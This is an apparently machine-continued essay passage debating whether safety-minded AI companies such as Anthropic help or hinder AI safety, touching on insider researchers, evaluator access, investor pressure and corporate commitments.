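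This is true, but it shows only that outsiders benefit from having allies inside, when the defenders need to show that worried people had to start the companies. Kissinger did not join the biological weapons programme to make it safer. OpenAI and Google would have employed some worried researchers even if Anthropic had never existed, and some of them would have resigned, leaked or signed letters.

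The reply is more convincing about evaluators. Anthropic offered METR employee-like access before any rival did. OpenAI's narrower programme suggests that evaluators would see less if they depended on reluctant companies. A law could require the same access everywhere, but in early December 2026 Amodei's proposal for one was still an outline.

Other critics doubt that a safety-minded company can remain a useful ally for long. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer depends on investors and cloud providers, who have little reason to spend billions on a model that its makers might refuse to sell. On this view, a company that keeps putting safety ahead of profit will lose their support to one that does not, whatever its founders believe or its charter requires, and only profit-seeking firms can stay at the frontier. In the break-even condition, rE moves towards rO until the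 gain from leading disappears, while the harm from lost time remains.

OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Altman and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment both fit this view. Karpf adds that Amodei was very worried about the pace of AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. However, Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms and delayed a training run, which a company seeking only profit would have been less likely to do. Neither decision made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier, so they do not show what it would do if caution meant falling behind.

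If these critics are right, a company's policy staff are lobbyists, and people who want strict laws should work for governments or independent groups instead. There would still be a case for doing technical safety research inside a company, because customers also want reliable models that follow instructions.
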